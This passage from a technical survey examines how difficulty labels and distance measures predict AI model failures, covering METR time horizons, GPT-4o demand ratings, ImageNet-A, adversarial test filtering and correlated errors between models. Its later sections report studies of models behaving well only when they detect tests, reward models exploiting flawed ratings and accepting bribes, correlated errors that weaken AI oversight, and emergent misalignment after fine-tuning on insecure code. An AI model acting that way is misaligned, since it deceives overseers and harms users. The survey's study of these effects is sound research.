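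The human times don't depend on the model, but h and β are fitted to its own successes and failures. They turn human times into a forecast, as the lines Guillory and colleagues fitted turn a distance into one. The forecast isn't circular if it covers tasks that weren't used to fit the curve. Kwa and colleagues point out that their method takes each task's difficulty from human times, whereas item response theory, the standard statistical approach in psychological testing, would have estimated it from the models' own results.

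The closest thing to a test on new tasks was a small set of repairs to METR's own software. Contractors took 5 to 18 times as long on these repairs as the people who maintain the code. The models did about as well as the contractors' times would predict, but worse than the maintainers' times would predict. Human time can therefore predict performance on new tasks, but only if one specifies which humans are timed. The contractors are probably the better comparison because, like the models, they were new to the code.

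Human completion times leave out other things that affect whether models succeed. Kwa and colleagues scored the longer tasks on 16 signs of "messiness", such as a changing environment or limited resources, and found that models did worse on messier tasks of the same length. The times also don't reflect how often people fail, so a task that half the professionals fail can have the same label as one they all finish. Of 558 human attempts at the longer tasks, 286 succeeded.

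The scale is also running short of tasks that the strongest models fail. In January 2026, METR (2026) released a revised collection, Time Horizon 1.1, with 31 tasks of eight hours or more, up from 14. METR also changed or removed tasks with confusing instructions, faulty scoring or loopholes that let a model score well without doing the work. By the time of METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), the strongest models succeeded at most of the tasks even in this collection. People could extend the scale by timing longer tasks, but each attempt would take days of skilled work. Until they do, the strongest models fail too rarely on timed tasks for anyone to tell whether human time still predicts their failures.

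### Rating what a task demands

Time gives a single number for tasks that may be hard for different reasons. Zhou and colleagues instead rate each item on 18 scales. Eleven cover abilities, such as logical reasoning and understanding text, and five cover fields of knowledge. The other two are atypicality, which is how unlikely the item is to have appeared in places like textbooks and the web, and volume, which depends on how long a competent person would need. A nineteenth rating gives the chance that a guess would be wrong.

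Volume is on the list because adding more of the same makes a test harder, as with the extra moves in the Tower of Hanoi. A model has more chances to make a mistake in ten simple additions than in one, even though each addition is just as easy.

The levels measure difficulty for people in general. About one person in ten can solve an item at level 2, one in a hundred at level 3 and one in ten thousand at level 5. A model's score on a test depends on the mix of levels in it. The researchers illustrate this with Llama-3.1-405B, a large open model that got 62% of a set of science questions right. Repeating the hardest questions 500 times would lower its score to below 40% without changing its success rate at each level.

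Atypicality is a rough estimate of distance from the training data, so the profile has separate numbers for difficulty and distance. But atypical items in the collection also tended to be demanding in other ways, which makes it hard to say how much difficulty and distance each contribute to failure.

To test the ratings, Zhou and colleagues ran 15 language models on 16,108 items from 63 tasks. For each model, they trained a random forest (a combination of many decision trees) to predict from an item's 19 ratings whether the model would answer it correctly. They compared it with two predictors that used the text of the question. One was a random forest that received the average of the words' embeddings from GloVe, an older method that gives each word the same embedding in every context. The other was Llama-3.1-8B, a small language model that they fine-tuned to predict success.

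They tested the forecasts on new items from familiar tasks, on entire tasks left out of the predictors' training, and on entire benchmarks left out. The table gives the AUROC for telling successes from failures. The averages give more weight to the more accurate of the 15 models.

| Test items | Demand ratings | Word embeddings | Fine-tuned Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
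| New tasks | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| New benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.69 |

On familiar tasks the ratings did no better than the fine-tuned model, though training a predictor on them took 4 seconds instead of 300 hours. On new benchmarks the ratings did better than both the fine-tuned model and the embeddings, and the embeddings did no better than guessing. Success rates forecast from the ratings were also closer to the actual rates there, differing by about 4 percentage points on average, compared with 11 and 12 for the other two.

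This is better evidence of predictive validity than a correlation with known results, because the researchers tested each predictor on benchmarks not used to train it. But the ratings had a smaller advantage than average for OpenAI's o1, the most accurate of the 15 models. Its AUROC on new benchmarks was 0.710 with the ratings and 0.704 with the fine-tuned model. The advantage was similarly small for some of the other reasoning models. Zhou and colleagues attribute this partly to a shortage of items hard enough to challenge the strongest models, a problem METR also has. None of the three predictors used the assessed model's own confidence, which is easier to obtain, so the comparison doesn't show whether the ratings improve on that baseline.

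### One model as rater, examinee and marker

The demand levels for all 16,108 items came from GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, rather than from people. GPT-4o was also one of the 15 models whose failures the ratings were supposed to predict. This could reintroduce circularity if GPT-4o rated items as demanding because it couldn't solve them.

GPT-4o is only a reference model for the other 14 models. Even for GPT-4o, the ratings are not defined by failures. Its instructions included the rubric and the item but not the correct answer or anyone's results, so the ratings pass the check of withholding the answers. They may reflect what GPT-4o finds confusing, which would make them model-relative for GPT-4o, like its confidence.

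If GPT-4o's ratings contained special information about its own failures, we would expect its lead in predictability over other models to be larger with the ratings than without them. In the published results, GPT-4o was the most predictable of the 15 models in all three conditions with the demand ratings, but it was also the most predictable for the fine-tuned Llama, which never saw the ratings. On new benchmarks, its lead over Llama-3.1-405B was 0.028 with the fine-tuned predictor and only 0.008 with the ratings.

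GPT-4o's ratings also agree fairly well with human judgement. Five of the researchers rated 900 items, three people to each item, and discussed their larger disagreements until they reached a consensus. On an index where 0.7 counts as good agreement, GPT-4o's agreement with that consensus averaged 0.86 and was at least 0.75 on every scale. Since the raters helped write the paper, a check by outsiders would be more convincing.

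A more serious risk comes from how the researchers cleaned the data. GPT-4o also judged whether each item's official answer was correct and whether the question was clear and objective, and the researchers removed the lowest-scoring items. They then had GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet mark GPT-4o's answers, and removed items on which the two disagreed. These steps and some smaller exclusions removed about 27% of the original 21,996 items.

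Many of those items probably were faulty. But if GPT-4o rejects a correct official answer because it can't solve the problem, the cleaning removes one of GPT-4o's failures from the data. This is a form of criterion contamination, since one model's mistakes affect which outcomes remain to be predicted. A researcher who checked 50 of the official answers that GPT-4o had rated as surely wrong agreed with GPT-4o in 32% of cases, disagreed in 6% and was uncertain about the rest. The text-based predictors used the same cleaned data, so this problem affects the absolute scores more clearly than the comparison between methods.

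Researchers could avoid most of this problem by using a different model for each of the rating, cleaning and marking, assessing none of those models, and having people check a sample of what the cleaning removes. The problem is likely to recur as others adopt the rubrics. *Scales++* (2025), which uses the rubrics to pick smaller sets of test items, also relies on GPT-4o's ratings.

### Human difficulty inside the model

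Difficulty labels are expensive if people have to supply them, and calculating them from a model's activations would be cheaper. Lugoloobi and Russell (2025), in *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, tried this with 60 open language models. They recorded each model's activations after it had read a problem and before it began to answer, then trained a linear probe (a weighted sum of the activations) to predict the problem's difficulty label.

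The labels for problems from American mathematics competitions and from Codeforces, a programming contest site, came from human contestants' results. The labels for GSM8K, the set of mathematical word problems that Hase and colleagues also used, came from other language models' results. On problems left out of the probe's training, the best rank correlations between predicted and actual labels were 0.88 for the mathematics competitions, 0.81 for Codeforces and 0.58 for GSM8K.

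Lugoloobi and Russell conclude that models represent difficulty for humans better than difficulty for language models. But they compared the two on different problems, using human labels for competition problems and model-based labels for GSM8K. Competition problems range from fairly easy to very hard, whereas GSM8K contains only grade-school mathematics, and problems of nearly equal difficulty are harder to rank.

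*LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) reports a fairer comparison, in which probes used the same activations to predict both human difficulty and the model's own success rate. The correlations were 0.83 to 0.87 for human difficulty but only 0.40 to 0.64 for success rate. Noise may explain part of the gap if the success rates come from a limited number of attempts. Even so, a probe can be very good at predicting a difficulty label and much worse at predicting failure, which is what a user needs to know. Human difficulty and difficulty for the model also diverged further as the models did more reasoning before answering.

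One advantage of human labels is that they don't change when models improve. Lugoloobi and Russell followed a small model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, through further training that raised its score on a mathematics test from 64.7% to 76.2%. Probes for human difficulty worked as well as before or better, while probes for difficulty based on other models lost up to half their accuracy in some layers. This was a single training run on one model, and label type is again confounded with problem set.

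### Failures on easy items

The main objection to all these labels is that human difficulty may be the wrong scale for machines. Zhou and colleagues begin by noting that language models can solve very hard college mathematics but struggle with some basic arithmetic, and Lugoloobi and Russell describe the same inconsistency. If models fail on things that people find easy, a scale based on people will wrongly place those failures at the easy end.

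Difficulty labels given by people or rubrics are sometimes wrong about where models fail, which shows that they aren't circular. If a model fails on an item labelled easy, that is evidence against the label, whereas a measure defined by failure would classify the item as hard. Avoiding circularity doesn't make the labels useful, though. That depends on how well they predict failure. Human difficulty labels have a good record for broad differences, such as between tasks that take people minutes and tasks that take hours, or between grade-school and college problems. Their record is weaker for single items and for reasoning models.

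An unexpected failure also matters more than an unexpected success. Nobody is harmed when a model solves a problem labelled hard, but people may not notice when it fails on one labelled easy, because they tend to check work where they expect mistakes. An accountant who uses a model may check how it handled a complicated tax rule but not whether it added up a column of figures correctly. Anyone deciding whether a label is safe to rely on would therefore want to know how often the model fails on items marked easy, which an overall correlation doesn't show.

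Researchers can meet part of the objection without giving up human labels. Zhou and colleagues kept the ratings the same for every model but let each model's predictor learn how much each demand mattered. A model that is weak at arithmetic can then have a low predicted chance of success on an item that requires a little arithmetic, even if people find the item easy. The same profiles can also produce a different order for each model, which avoids the problem of the two models that ranked sets A, B and C differently.

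Reweighting the ratings can't help predict a failure if none of them covers its cause. Zhao and colleagues' models failed on puzzles shorter than those they were trained on. A difficulty label would have wrongly predicted that the models would do better on these puzzles, but comparing the lengths of the test and training strings would have shown the risk of failure.

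## What goes wrong when test cases are chosen because a model failed them, and do other models help?

Researchers check a distance measure or difficulty label against test cases, which were often chosen because a model failed them. Failure then influences the result even if the researchers fixed their measure in advance and withheld the answers. Choosing cases this way is reasonable because a test that every model passes can't show which model is better, but it also changes what the scores mean.

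### Photographs that two networks got wrong

Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, set out to collect photographs that are easy for people to label but hard for image classifiers. They downloaded pictures of 200 ImageNet classes from websites such as iNaturalist and Flickr, then ran two ResNet-50s on ten crops of each. They discarded a picture if either network labelled any crop correctly or gave the right label more than 15% confidence. They also limited how often the same mistake could recur, and picked clear pictures by hand from what was left. The resulting dataset, ImageNet-A, has 7,500 photographs, and the researchers estimate that people label about 90% of them correctly.

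The researchers started with 81,413 photographs of dragonflies. They removed 89% of these because at least one of the two networks recognised the dragonfly or came fairly close, which left 8,925. Limiting repeated mistakes reduced this to 1,452, and the researchers chose 80 of those. A low score on ImageNet-A doesn't show how often a network fails on photographs from these websites, because the dataset contains only about one in a thousand of the dragonfly photographs, picked from the failures.

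Guillory and colleagues measured how much accuracy their 12 networks lost between ordinary ImageNet photographs and ImageNet-A. The ResNet-50 lost the most, at 91.8 percentage points, while the others lost between 74 and 89. ResNet-34 and ResNet-101, a smaller and a larger version of the same design, each lost 88 points, so selecting images that the ResNet-50 got wrong probably added about four points more to its loss than to theirs. AlexNet, the oldest of the networks, lost only 74 points because it was less accurate on the ordinary photographs to begin with. Hendrycks and colleagues report that it got just 1.77% of ImageNet-A right.

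When Hendrycks and colleagues trained a new ResNet-50 from scratch, one not used to choose the photographs, it got only 2.17% right. VGG-19 and DenseNet-121, two different designs, scored 2.11% and 2.16%. The failures of the two networks used to choose the photographs therefore predicted the failures of others, as Meehl's argument requires. They did so very well for networks of the same generation and less well for later designs. Res2Net-152 scored 22.4%, and DeiT-base, which uses the transformer design instead of the convolutions in the other networks, scored 28.2%. Both still did far worse than the 90% or so that ordinary classifiers reach on ordinary pictures of these classes.

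Distance may not explain why the networks failed on ImageNet-A. Hendrycks and colleagues used a separate network's activations to calculate the Fréchet distance, and found that ImageNet-A lay about 50 from ordinary ImageNet pictures, whereas two ordinary sets lay about 1 apart. But ImageNet-A's pictures came from different websites than ImageNet's, and so did the pictures that were discarded because the networks recognised them. The discarded pictures may be just as far away, which someone could check by calculating the same distance for them. Another of the paper's results also fits poorly with the distance explanation. The researchers trained a ResNet-50 further on 80% of ImageNet-A, which should have brought the remaining 20% closer to its training data, but it still got less than 2% of them right.

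### A second attempt at the same items

A model's failures are partly due to chance. A language model usually picks its words with some randomness, so it may solve a problem on one attempt and fail on the next. An image classifier normally gives the same answer each time, but a newly trained copy may give a different one. If people keep only the items a model failed once, they keep some that it failed by chance along with those that are hard for it.

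Suppose a language model attempts 10,000 items. Its chance of answering correctly is 90% on each item in one half and 50% on each item in the other. We keep the items it fails, then let it try them again.

| Chance of a correct answer | Items | Expected failures, first attempt | Of these, correct on second attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5,000 | 500 | 450 |
| 50% | 5,000 | 2,500 | 1,250 |
| Total | 10,000 | 3,000 | 1,700 |

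On the 3,000 items we kept, the model scored 0% the first time and about 57% the second time, although it hadn't changed. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. If a developer had released a new version between the two attempts, it would have seemed much better than the old one.

The kept items are harder for the model, which averages 57% on them and 70% on the full collection. Greater difficulty accounts for about 13 points of the fall from 70% to 0%, and luck accounts for the other 57. The proportions depend on how consistent the model is. If its chance of getting an item in the harder half right were 10% instead of 50%, we would keep 5,000 items and it would get only 18% of them right on the second attempt. The newly trained ResNet-50's score of 2.17% suggests that failures on ImageNet-A are close to fully consistent, probably because two networks each had to misclassify a photograph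 in ten crops.

Selection also makes a model look overconfident. Suppose the language model is perfectly calibrated, reporting 90% confidence on the easier items and 50% on the harder ones. On the 3,000 failures, its average confidence is 57% and its accuracy is 0%, so using confidence to forecast accuracy on them would give an error of 57 points despite the model's calibration. This may partly explain why the difference of confidences, which predicted accuracy well under natural shifts in Guillory and colleagues' experiment, did so badly on ImageNet-A. They kept ImageNet-A separate from the natural shifts because its makers had used a classifier's predictions to build it.

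Anyone who has to select items by failure can discard the results used for the selection and run the model again. In the example this gives 57%, which is the right figure for those items but not for the collection they came from.

### Benchmarks that leave out the successes

People can also select whole datasets by failure. *WILDS* (2020) is a collection of datasets with real-world shifts, limited to those where the shift caused a large drop in the performance of standard models. The paper also discusses datasets that were excluded because their real-world shifts did not cause large drops.

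The rule makes sense for researchers who want to develop more robust models, because they can't reduce a drop that doesn't exist. But it makes the collection unsuitable for measuring how often shifts cause failures or for testing whether a distance predicts them. In the earlier example, the model failed on 14 of 20 far test sets and 5 of 20 near ones. A rule like the one in WILDS would keep the 19 failures and remove the 21 successes. The failure rate would then be 100% for both far and near sets, so a distance that worked would look useless. Someone who looked only at the far sets would wrongly conclude that distance always leads to failure.

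A distance could still predict which of the remaining drops are largest. To test whether it separates harmful shifts from harmless ones, researchers would need to put the excluded datasets back. This is easier because the paper discusses them.

*Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) applies the selection to single questions. Its questions are very hard and range from mathematics to the humanities, and its organisers used the errors of leading models to filter them. At launch, GPT-4o got 2.3% of the text-only questions right, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 4.3%, o1 7.8% and o3-mini 13.4%. If a model was used to filter the questions, its low score is largely a product of the filter, and the few it got right may be due to luck on a second attempt. That luck can't have added much to the scores, since they stayed so close to zero. A later model that scores far higher has almost certainly improved, unless it has seen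 the answers.

The launch results also show calibration errors between 73% and 89%, so the models were usually confident in their wrong answers. Some of that is probably real overconfidence, but selecting questions that models failed would produce some of it even in a well-calibrated model, as with the 3,000 failed items.

Keeping only the questions a model fails also concentrates errors in the answer key. If the official answer is wrong, a model that solves the problem correctly counts as failing, and the question stays in. Suppose 20 of 1,000 submitted questions have a wrong official answer, and the filtering model solves 80% of the other 980. The filter keeps 196 sound questions and all 20 faulty ones, so the share of faulty questions rises from 2% to 9%. With a stronger model that solves 90% of the sound questions, the faulty share rises to 17%.

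*The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) gives an idea of how common such mistakes are in the exam. It closely reviewed 99 physics questions that required several steps of reasoning, and found that the official answer to 16 was incorrect or made no physical sense. The count doesn't show how many of these errors are due to the filter, since very hard questions are also hard to check. But a model that answered all 99 correctly would lose about 16 percentage points under the original key, and someone might then attribute those 16 "failures" to the questions' distance from the model's training data.

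### Tests that single out one kind of model

Choosing test items because one model failed them may make the test harder for that model and its relatives than for others. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, measured this with 18 language models, all far smaller than those of 2026. They used four existing datasets, two that test whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another and two that test common sense with multiple-choice questions.

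They filtered each dataset with AFLite, a procedure that uses one model as the adversary. AFLite trains many simple classifiers on the adversary's internal representations of random parts of the training data, then discards the test items that most of these classifiers get right. It repeats this until few items are left to discard. The researchers ran AFLite with each of the 18 models as the adversary, then scored separately trained versions of all 18 on the remaining items.

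The stronger the adversary used for filtering, the harder the remaining test was for all models. On MNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering. After filtering with the strongest adversary, none scored above 45%, and guessing would give about 33%. Failures therefore carried over from one model to others, as with ImageNet-A.

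The ranking of the models changed from one adversary to the next. When a model took the test that its own pretrained version had filtered, it usually fell several places and never rose. The researchers had trained the two versions separately, so the drop can't be due to luck in a single training run. The two versions shared weaknesses because they had the same pretraining. Some of the changes in ranking are due to chance, because when every model scores between 35% and 45%, a few lucky answers can move one of them several places.

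Phang and colleagues found a similar pattern in ANLI, a dataset of items people wrote to fool a particular model. In the two rounds that targeted RoBERTa-Large, that model later scored markedly below chance, while most other models scored at about chance and the largest scored above it. If the items were simply difficult, we would expect RoBERTa-Large to score at about chance, not below it.

The filter also tended to keep items on which people disagreed. Five people had labelled each item in the two sentence datasets, and at least three had to agree. Stronger adversaries left items with lower average agreement. Such items might be difficult, ambiguous or mislabelled, and we can't tell which from the labels alone. Phang and colleagues advise against measuring a test's difficulty with the model that helped to build it, though they don't reject tests built this way.

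### A scale set by other models

The usual remedy is to use other models' failures to identify hard items. Suppose a second model has the same chance as the first of answering each of the 10,000 items correctly, but its random errors are independent of the first model's. If we keep the 3,000 items that the second model fails, the first model scores 57% on both its first and second attempts. There is no false improvement, and the score reflects only how hard the items are.

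One reference model still has luck of its own, so researchers prefer to use many. Item response theory combines their results into a scale. In its simplest form, the Rasch model,

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

Each model has one number for ability, and each item has one number for difficulty. If the two are equal, the model has a 50% chance of answering correctly. The chance is 73% if ability is one unit higher than difficulty and 27% if it is one unit lower. A program finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit a table of which models got which items right. The chances depend only on the difference between ability and difficulty, so adding 5 to every ability and difficulty would not change them.

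With only one model in the table, the difficulties would just restate its failures. With thousands, the formula could be wrong, as Shepard's maps could, because there are far more results than numbers to fit them with. If 5,611 models each answer 1,170 questions, there are about 6.6 million results and only 6,781 abilities and difficulties. The formula's strongest claim is that the items have the same order of difficulty for every model. In the earlier example of two models and three test sets, model 1 did better on set A than on set B and model 2 did the reverse, which no choice of abilities and difficulties can reproduce.

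To forecast a new model's failures, we also need to estimate its ability by first scoring it on some items. If its estimated ability is 1, the formula predicts that it will get about 27% of items with a difficulty of 2 right. As with METR's time horizons, the forecast must be about items that weren't used to fit it.

Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, built such scales for six collections of questions, including school science, mathematical word problems and multi-step mysteries. They used results from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public table of test scores, covering between 4,354 and 5,870 language models per collection. They sorted the questions in each collection into ten equal groups, from easiest to hardest.

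Models from the Qwen3 family, whose results were not used to set the scale, became consistently less accurate from the easiest of its ten groups of questions to the hardest. The scale therefore predicted these models' failures too, though putting ten large groups in the right order is easier than predicting which individual questions a model will miss.

The model-based difficulty scales mostly correlated weakly with human difficulty labels. The number of steps in a solution had a rank correlation of 0.49 with model-based difficulty on one set of mathematical problems and −0.08 on another. The questions hardest for models could include some that people find among the easiest. On such questions, a model-based scale has an advantage over human labels.

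Kordi and colleagues also treated the difference in difficulty between training and test questions as a kind of distance. They trained a model on one of the ten groups and tested it on the other nine, repeating this for every group and for seven models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. The gains were usually largest on groups of similar difficulty and shrank as the difference grew, sometimes until the model did worse than without the extra training. For example, after training on the easiest tenth of MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions, the largest model did well on the neighbouring groups but badly on the harder half.

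This seems to conflict with Hase and colleagues' finding that easy examples work almost as well as hard ones. Kordi and colleagues suggest that human labels group together items of very different difficulty for models, which would hide the effect, and that two or three broad levels are too coarse to reveal it. But their own results aren't uniform. On the school science questions, training on any group made almost no difference to the others, so we can't tell from those questions whether the distance matters.

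### When the other models make the same mistakes

A scale built from thousands of models may still not be independent of any one of them, because the models may have a lot in common. Many use the same designs, learned from much the same text, or are adapted from a few base models. Kordi and colleagues tested Qwen3 on a scale built without it, but earlier Qwen models are popular starting points for other models, so the scale may be partly based on models related to Qwen3.

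In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions they both got wrong. The average was 60% among 71 models on one leaderboard, compared with 33% if they had chosen wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on another leaderboard, it was 42%, compared with about 13% at random. Models from the same company or with the same base design agreed more often. So did more accurate models, even after the researchers allowed for company and design.

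One pair, a Google model and a model from the company Writer, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. The researchers know of no publicly stated connection between them. If we used one to set a difficulty scale for the other, we would in effect be defining difficulty by the assessed model's own failures without realising it.

For a difficulty scale, whether models fail the same questions matters more than whether they give the same wrong answers. Two models could fail mostly different questions and still agree whenever they both fail. Models can also agree for innocent reasons. Some wrong options are tempting to anyone, and if the answer key is wrong, two accurate models will both give the true answer and be marked wrong.

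An older measure, error consistency, deals directly with which questions two models fail. If c_obs is the share of questions on which both are right or both are wrong, and c_exp is the share we would expect by chance from their accuracies, then

k = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

Two models that are each right on 90% of questions would both be right on 81% and both wrong on 1% if their errors were independent, so their expected agreement, c_exp, is 0.82. If their observed agreement, c_obs, is 0.91, then k is 0.5 and both models fail on 5.5% of the questions instead of 1%.

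Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, extend this measure by counting different wrong answers as disagreement and by using the probabilities that models give to each option instead of only their final choices. They divided 130 language models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, beyond the similarity that their accuracy would produce by chance. Similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, so difficulty doesn't seem to explain the trend. The study covers models available by early 2025, and the trend may not have continued since.

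Shared mistakes reduce how much a large number of reference models can tell us. If n models have an average correlation of ρ between their results on an item, the average of those results is about as reliable as one from

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

unrelated models. With 5,000 models and a correlation of only 0.1, this is about 10. Adding another 5,000 models of the same sort would hardly help, but adding a few very different ones might.

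Shared mistakes also matter when one model marks another's answers. Goel and colleagues asked nine language models to judge other models' free-text answers without seeing the correct answers, and every judge tended to give higher marks to models that made mistakes similar to its own. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct but only 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the small Qwen model scored 41% on multiple-choice versions of the questions and Llama scored 51%. Using a different model as the marker, as seemed advisable for Zhou and colleagues' ratings, is therefore not enough if the two models are closely related.

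Shared mistakes are partly useful for forecasting, because the reference models' failures predict a new model's failures better the more similar the models are. But the resulting scale measures what is hard for models of that kind and may mislead us about other kinds, as the failures of ImageNet-A's convolutional networks would have misled us about DeiT. To find out how widely a scale applies, researchers could set it without using any models similar to the one being assessed, or set it with one year's models and test it on the next year's. Kordi and colleagues acknowledge that the difficulty of their items could change as models change.

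A difficulty scale based on other models' results is least informative about a model stronger than all of them. If every reference model fails two questions, the scale rates them as equally hard, even though one may be just beyond the best reference model and the other far beyond any model likely to exist soon. A stronger model might solve the first and fail the second.

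## What can a distance measure do where failures cannot be observed?

Researchers test a distance measure by comparing it with failures that someone has counted, but the most serious failures of highly capable AI systems may be impossible to count.

People may be unable to judge whether a model's answer is correct. If a model writes a flawed proof in a field few mathematicians follow, a reviewer who can't find the mistake will mark it correct. Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, add that a model trained on human ratings may learn to exploit the flaws in those ratings instead of following instructions.

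The bad outcome may also be too rare or too harmful to observe. Suppose an agent with permission to delete files completes 1,000 independent test tasks without destroying anything important. At the usual 95% confidence level, its true failure rate could still be as high as 0.3%, or 3,000 failures in a million tasks. And if a failure would be irreversible, testers can't provoke it just to collect data.

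A model might also behave well during tests only because it detects them. Its failures would then occur only in use, where people may not be checking.

Where failures cannot be observed, a failure-defined distance is misleading as well as circular. It counts a case as far only when someone sees the model fail, so it counts every undetected error as near. An independently defined distance avoids that mistake, but researchers can't check whether it is useful. If nobody could have seen the failures in the earlier example of forty test sets, the observed failure rate would have been 0% for near and far sets alike.

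Researchers therefore have to validate the measure where failures are visible and assume that it still works where they aren't. That assumption is itself a generalisation. To argue that the hidden cases are close enough to the visible ones, they would need a second distance, between kinds of shift, and would have the same trouble validating it.

### Shifts that people can score

GENIES explicitly attempts to carry results over in this way. Clymer and colleagues compare it to testing aircraft parts in a wind tunnel. They fine-tune a model on one dataset and test it on another, both with known answers. They hope the step between the two resembles the step from answers people can verify to answers they can't. For example, if a model trained on simple mathematics also judges university-level problems well, it is more likely to judge even harder ones well.

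The models are reward models, which predict which of two responses better follows an instruction. Developers use reward models to train and monitor other systems. The researchers built theirs from open language models with 3 to 30 billion parameters, all small and old by 2026 standards.

They created 69 shifts in eight categories. Six categories contain "extreme" shifts, such as from Python programming to American history, from English to Spanish, or from easy questions to hard ones. They define difficulty by how many English-speaking people could evaluate the task. The other two contain "probing" shifts, which test for suspected mistakes. In one, the better response is always the shorter one in training and the longer one in the test.

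A low score might mean only that the model knows nothing about the new subject. To allow for this, they calculate

elicitation = accuracy after training on the first dataset / accuracy the model can reach when trained on the second

After training on Python problems, the largest model, LLaMA-30B, judged 84% of the history questions correctly (guessing would get 50%), which gives an elicitation of 87%.

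The same model generalised moderately well from easy Raven puzzles, which ask for the missing piece of a visual pattern, to much harder ones, where it scored 75%. The paper calls this figure accuracy in one place and elicitation in another. The two measures are probably close here, since models trained directly on the harder puzzles did very well.

These successes were misleading. When an instruction offered the model $100 to disobey it, the reward model often scored the disobedient response higher. Adding a bribe to an ordinary instruction changes the text much less than moving from Python to history, but it caused the worse failure. Clymer and colleagues conclude that the model had not learned to judge whether a response follows instructions. It seems to prefer responses that resemble ordinary internet text, which are usually also the ones that follow instructions.

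Across the 69 shifts, accuracy after fine-tuning did correlate, at 0.7, with how often the language model before any fine-tuning gave the correct response a lower perplexity than the incorrect one. But calculating this requires knowing which response is correct, so nobody could use it on answers that people can't judge.

Across the shifts, LLaMA-30B's accuracy also correlated with that of smaller models, at 0.95 for LLaMA-13B and 0.74 for a 3-billion-parameter model from another family. Researchers could therefore use small models as reference models for a larger one, although the models tested differ in size by at most a factor of ten.

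### How Clymer and colleagues chose the 15 benchmark shifts

From the 69 shifts, the researchers selected 15 for the GENIES benchmark, aiming for a diverse set on which models did not generalise well after standard fine-tuning. The easy-to-hard Raven test, for instance, was not selected. The researchers had defined each shift without reference to observed failures, so the definitions are not circular. But they used those failures to select the 15, so the average score, as with ImageNet-A and WILDS, doesn't show how often models fail under shifts in general.

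The selection also affects comparisons between methods. The table shows how much two training methods improved on the untrained model's choices, as a percentage of what the model could achieve. LoRA is the standard fine-tuning method, and Mass Mean Shift uses a direction in the model's activations to judge responses.

| Method | 15 benchmark shifts | Extreme shifts | Probing shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
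| Mass Mean Shift | 12% | 7% | 14% |
| LoRA | 4% | 7% | 9% |

Mass Mean Shift leads by 8 points on the benchmark, but by only 5 on the probing shifts and not at all on the extreme ones. Part of its benchmark lead probably arose because the researchers picked shifts on which standard fine-tuning had done badly. Phang and colleagues found the same kind of disadvantage for models that had been used to filter the test they were evaluated on.

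### From insecure code to unrelated questions

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported the effects of fine-tuning language models on coding answers that contained security flaws. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts that the models then wrote insecure code and also gave toxic and otherwise harmful responses to general prompts. This effect, called emergent misalignment, was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. It is an exception to what people who rely on distances between inputs tend to expect, which is that the effects of training fade on inputs that look less like the training data.

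One of the unrelated prompts was "I am bored". It shares almost no words with a request for code and has a different topic, so no one comparing the two texts would have expected the change. The comparison also could not have explained why the effect disappeared in the control experiments, where models trained on secure code, or on insecure code presented as educational, did not become misaligned.

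Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, make an even cleaner comparison. They took chemistry questions from StackOverflow and trained one model on the most upvoted answers and another on the most downvoted. Both became broadly misaligned, but the model trained on downvoted answers became more so. The training questions were identical, so any distance from them to a test question is the same for both models. A distance between inputs does not capture the difference in the training answers.

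The effect isn't limited to code. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) lists 49 fine-tuning datasets from 19 domains, including medical advice, mathematics and sports, and reports that 41 of them induce the effect. The list comes from research on the effect and related phenomena, so it doesn't show that 41 in 49 narrow datasets in general are harmful.

Similarity still matters if researchers measure it in the right respect. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) separates the task a model performs, such as tutoring or critique, from the subject. Misalignment carried over more when either was similar, but the task mattered more. Models trained to be bad tutors stayed bad tutors in other subjects, while changing the task sharply reduced the effect even when the subjects were close. Researchers can categorise tasks and subjects before running any model, so this distance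 is model-independent. It would have predicted where misalignment was likely to be strongest, but not that misalignment would appear in answer to "I am bored".

### Forecasting misalignment before training

A measure based on a model's activations might capture connections that aren't apparent from the words. Some researchers look for directions in the activations that correspond to personas, which are types of character the model has learned from human writing. Fine-tuning on bad advice may strengthen a malicious persona, which would affect answers on every subject. Researchers have to measure the activations before fine-tuning to forecast this effect.

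Zhang and colleagues measured the activations produced by test questions before fine-tuning. They projected these onto 150 directions and fitted a linear model to predict how well aligned the answers would be after fine-tuning. On questions left out of the fitting, the linear model explained between 20% and 50% of the variation in alignment scores, so the activations contained information about failures that had not yet happened.

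The researchers needed scores from the fine-tuned model to fit the predictor, so it can forecast that model's answers to further questions but not the effect of a new training dataset. They tested only two related 32-billion-parameter models in this experiment and used other language models to score the answers. They also point out that the original model alone can't determine the pattern of misalignment, because different training datasets produce different patterns in the same model.

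In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) set a harder test by trying to predict which combinations of model, dataset and type of misbehaviour would fail. They used 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 types of misbehaviour, such as deception or excessive agreement with users. A combination counted as a failure if fine-tuning on the dataset raised the misbehaviour rate significantly, and by more than harmless fine-tuning usually did in that model. They fitted their forecaster on the weaker models and tested it on the five strongest, using datasets it had not seen.

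The forecaster combines four numbers:

- how often that type of misbehaviour emerged in earlier training runs
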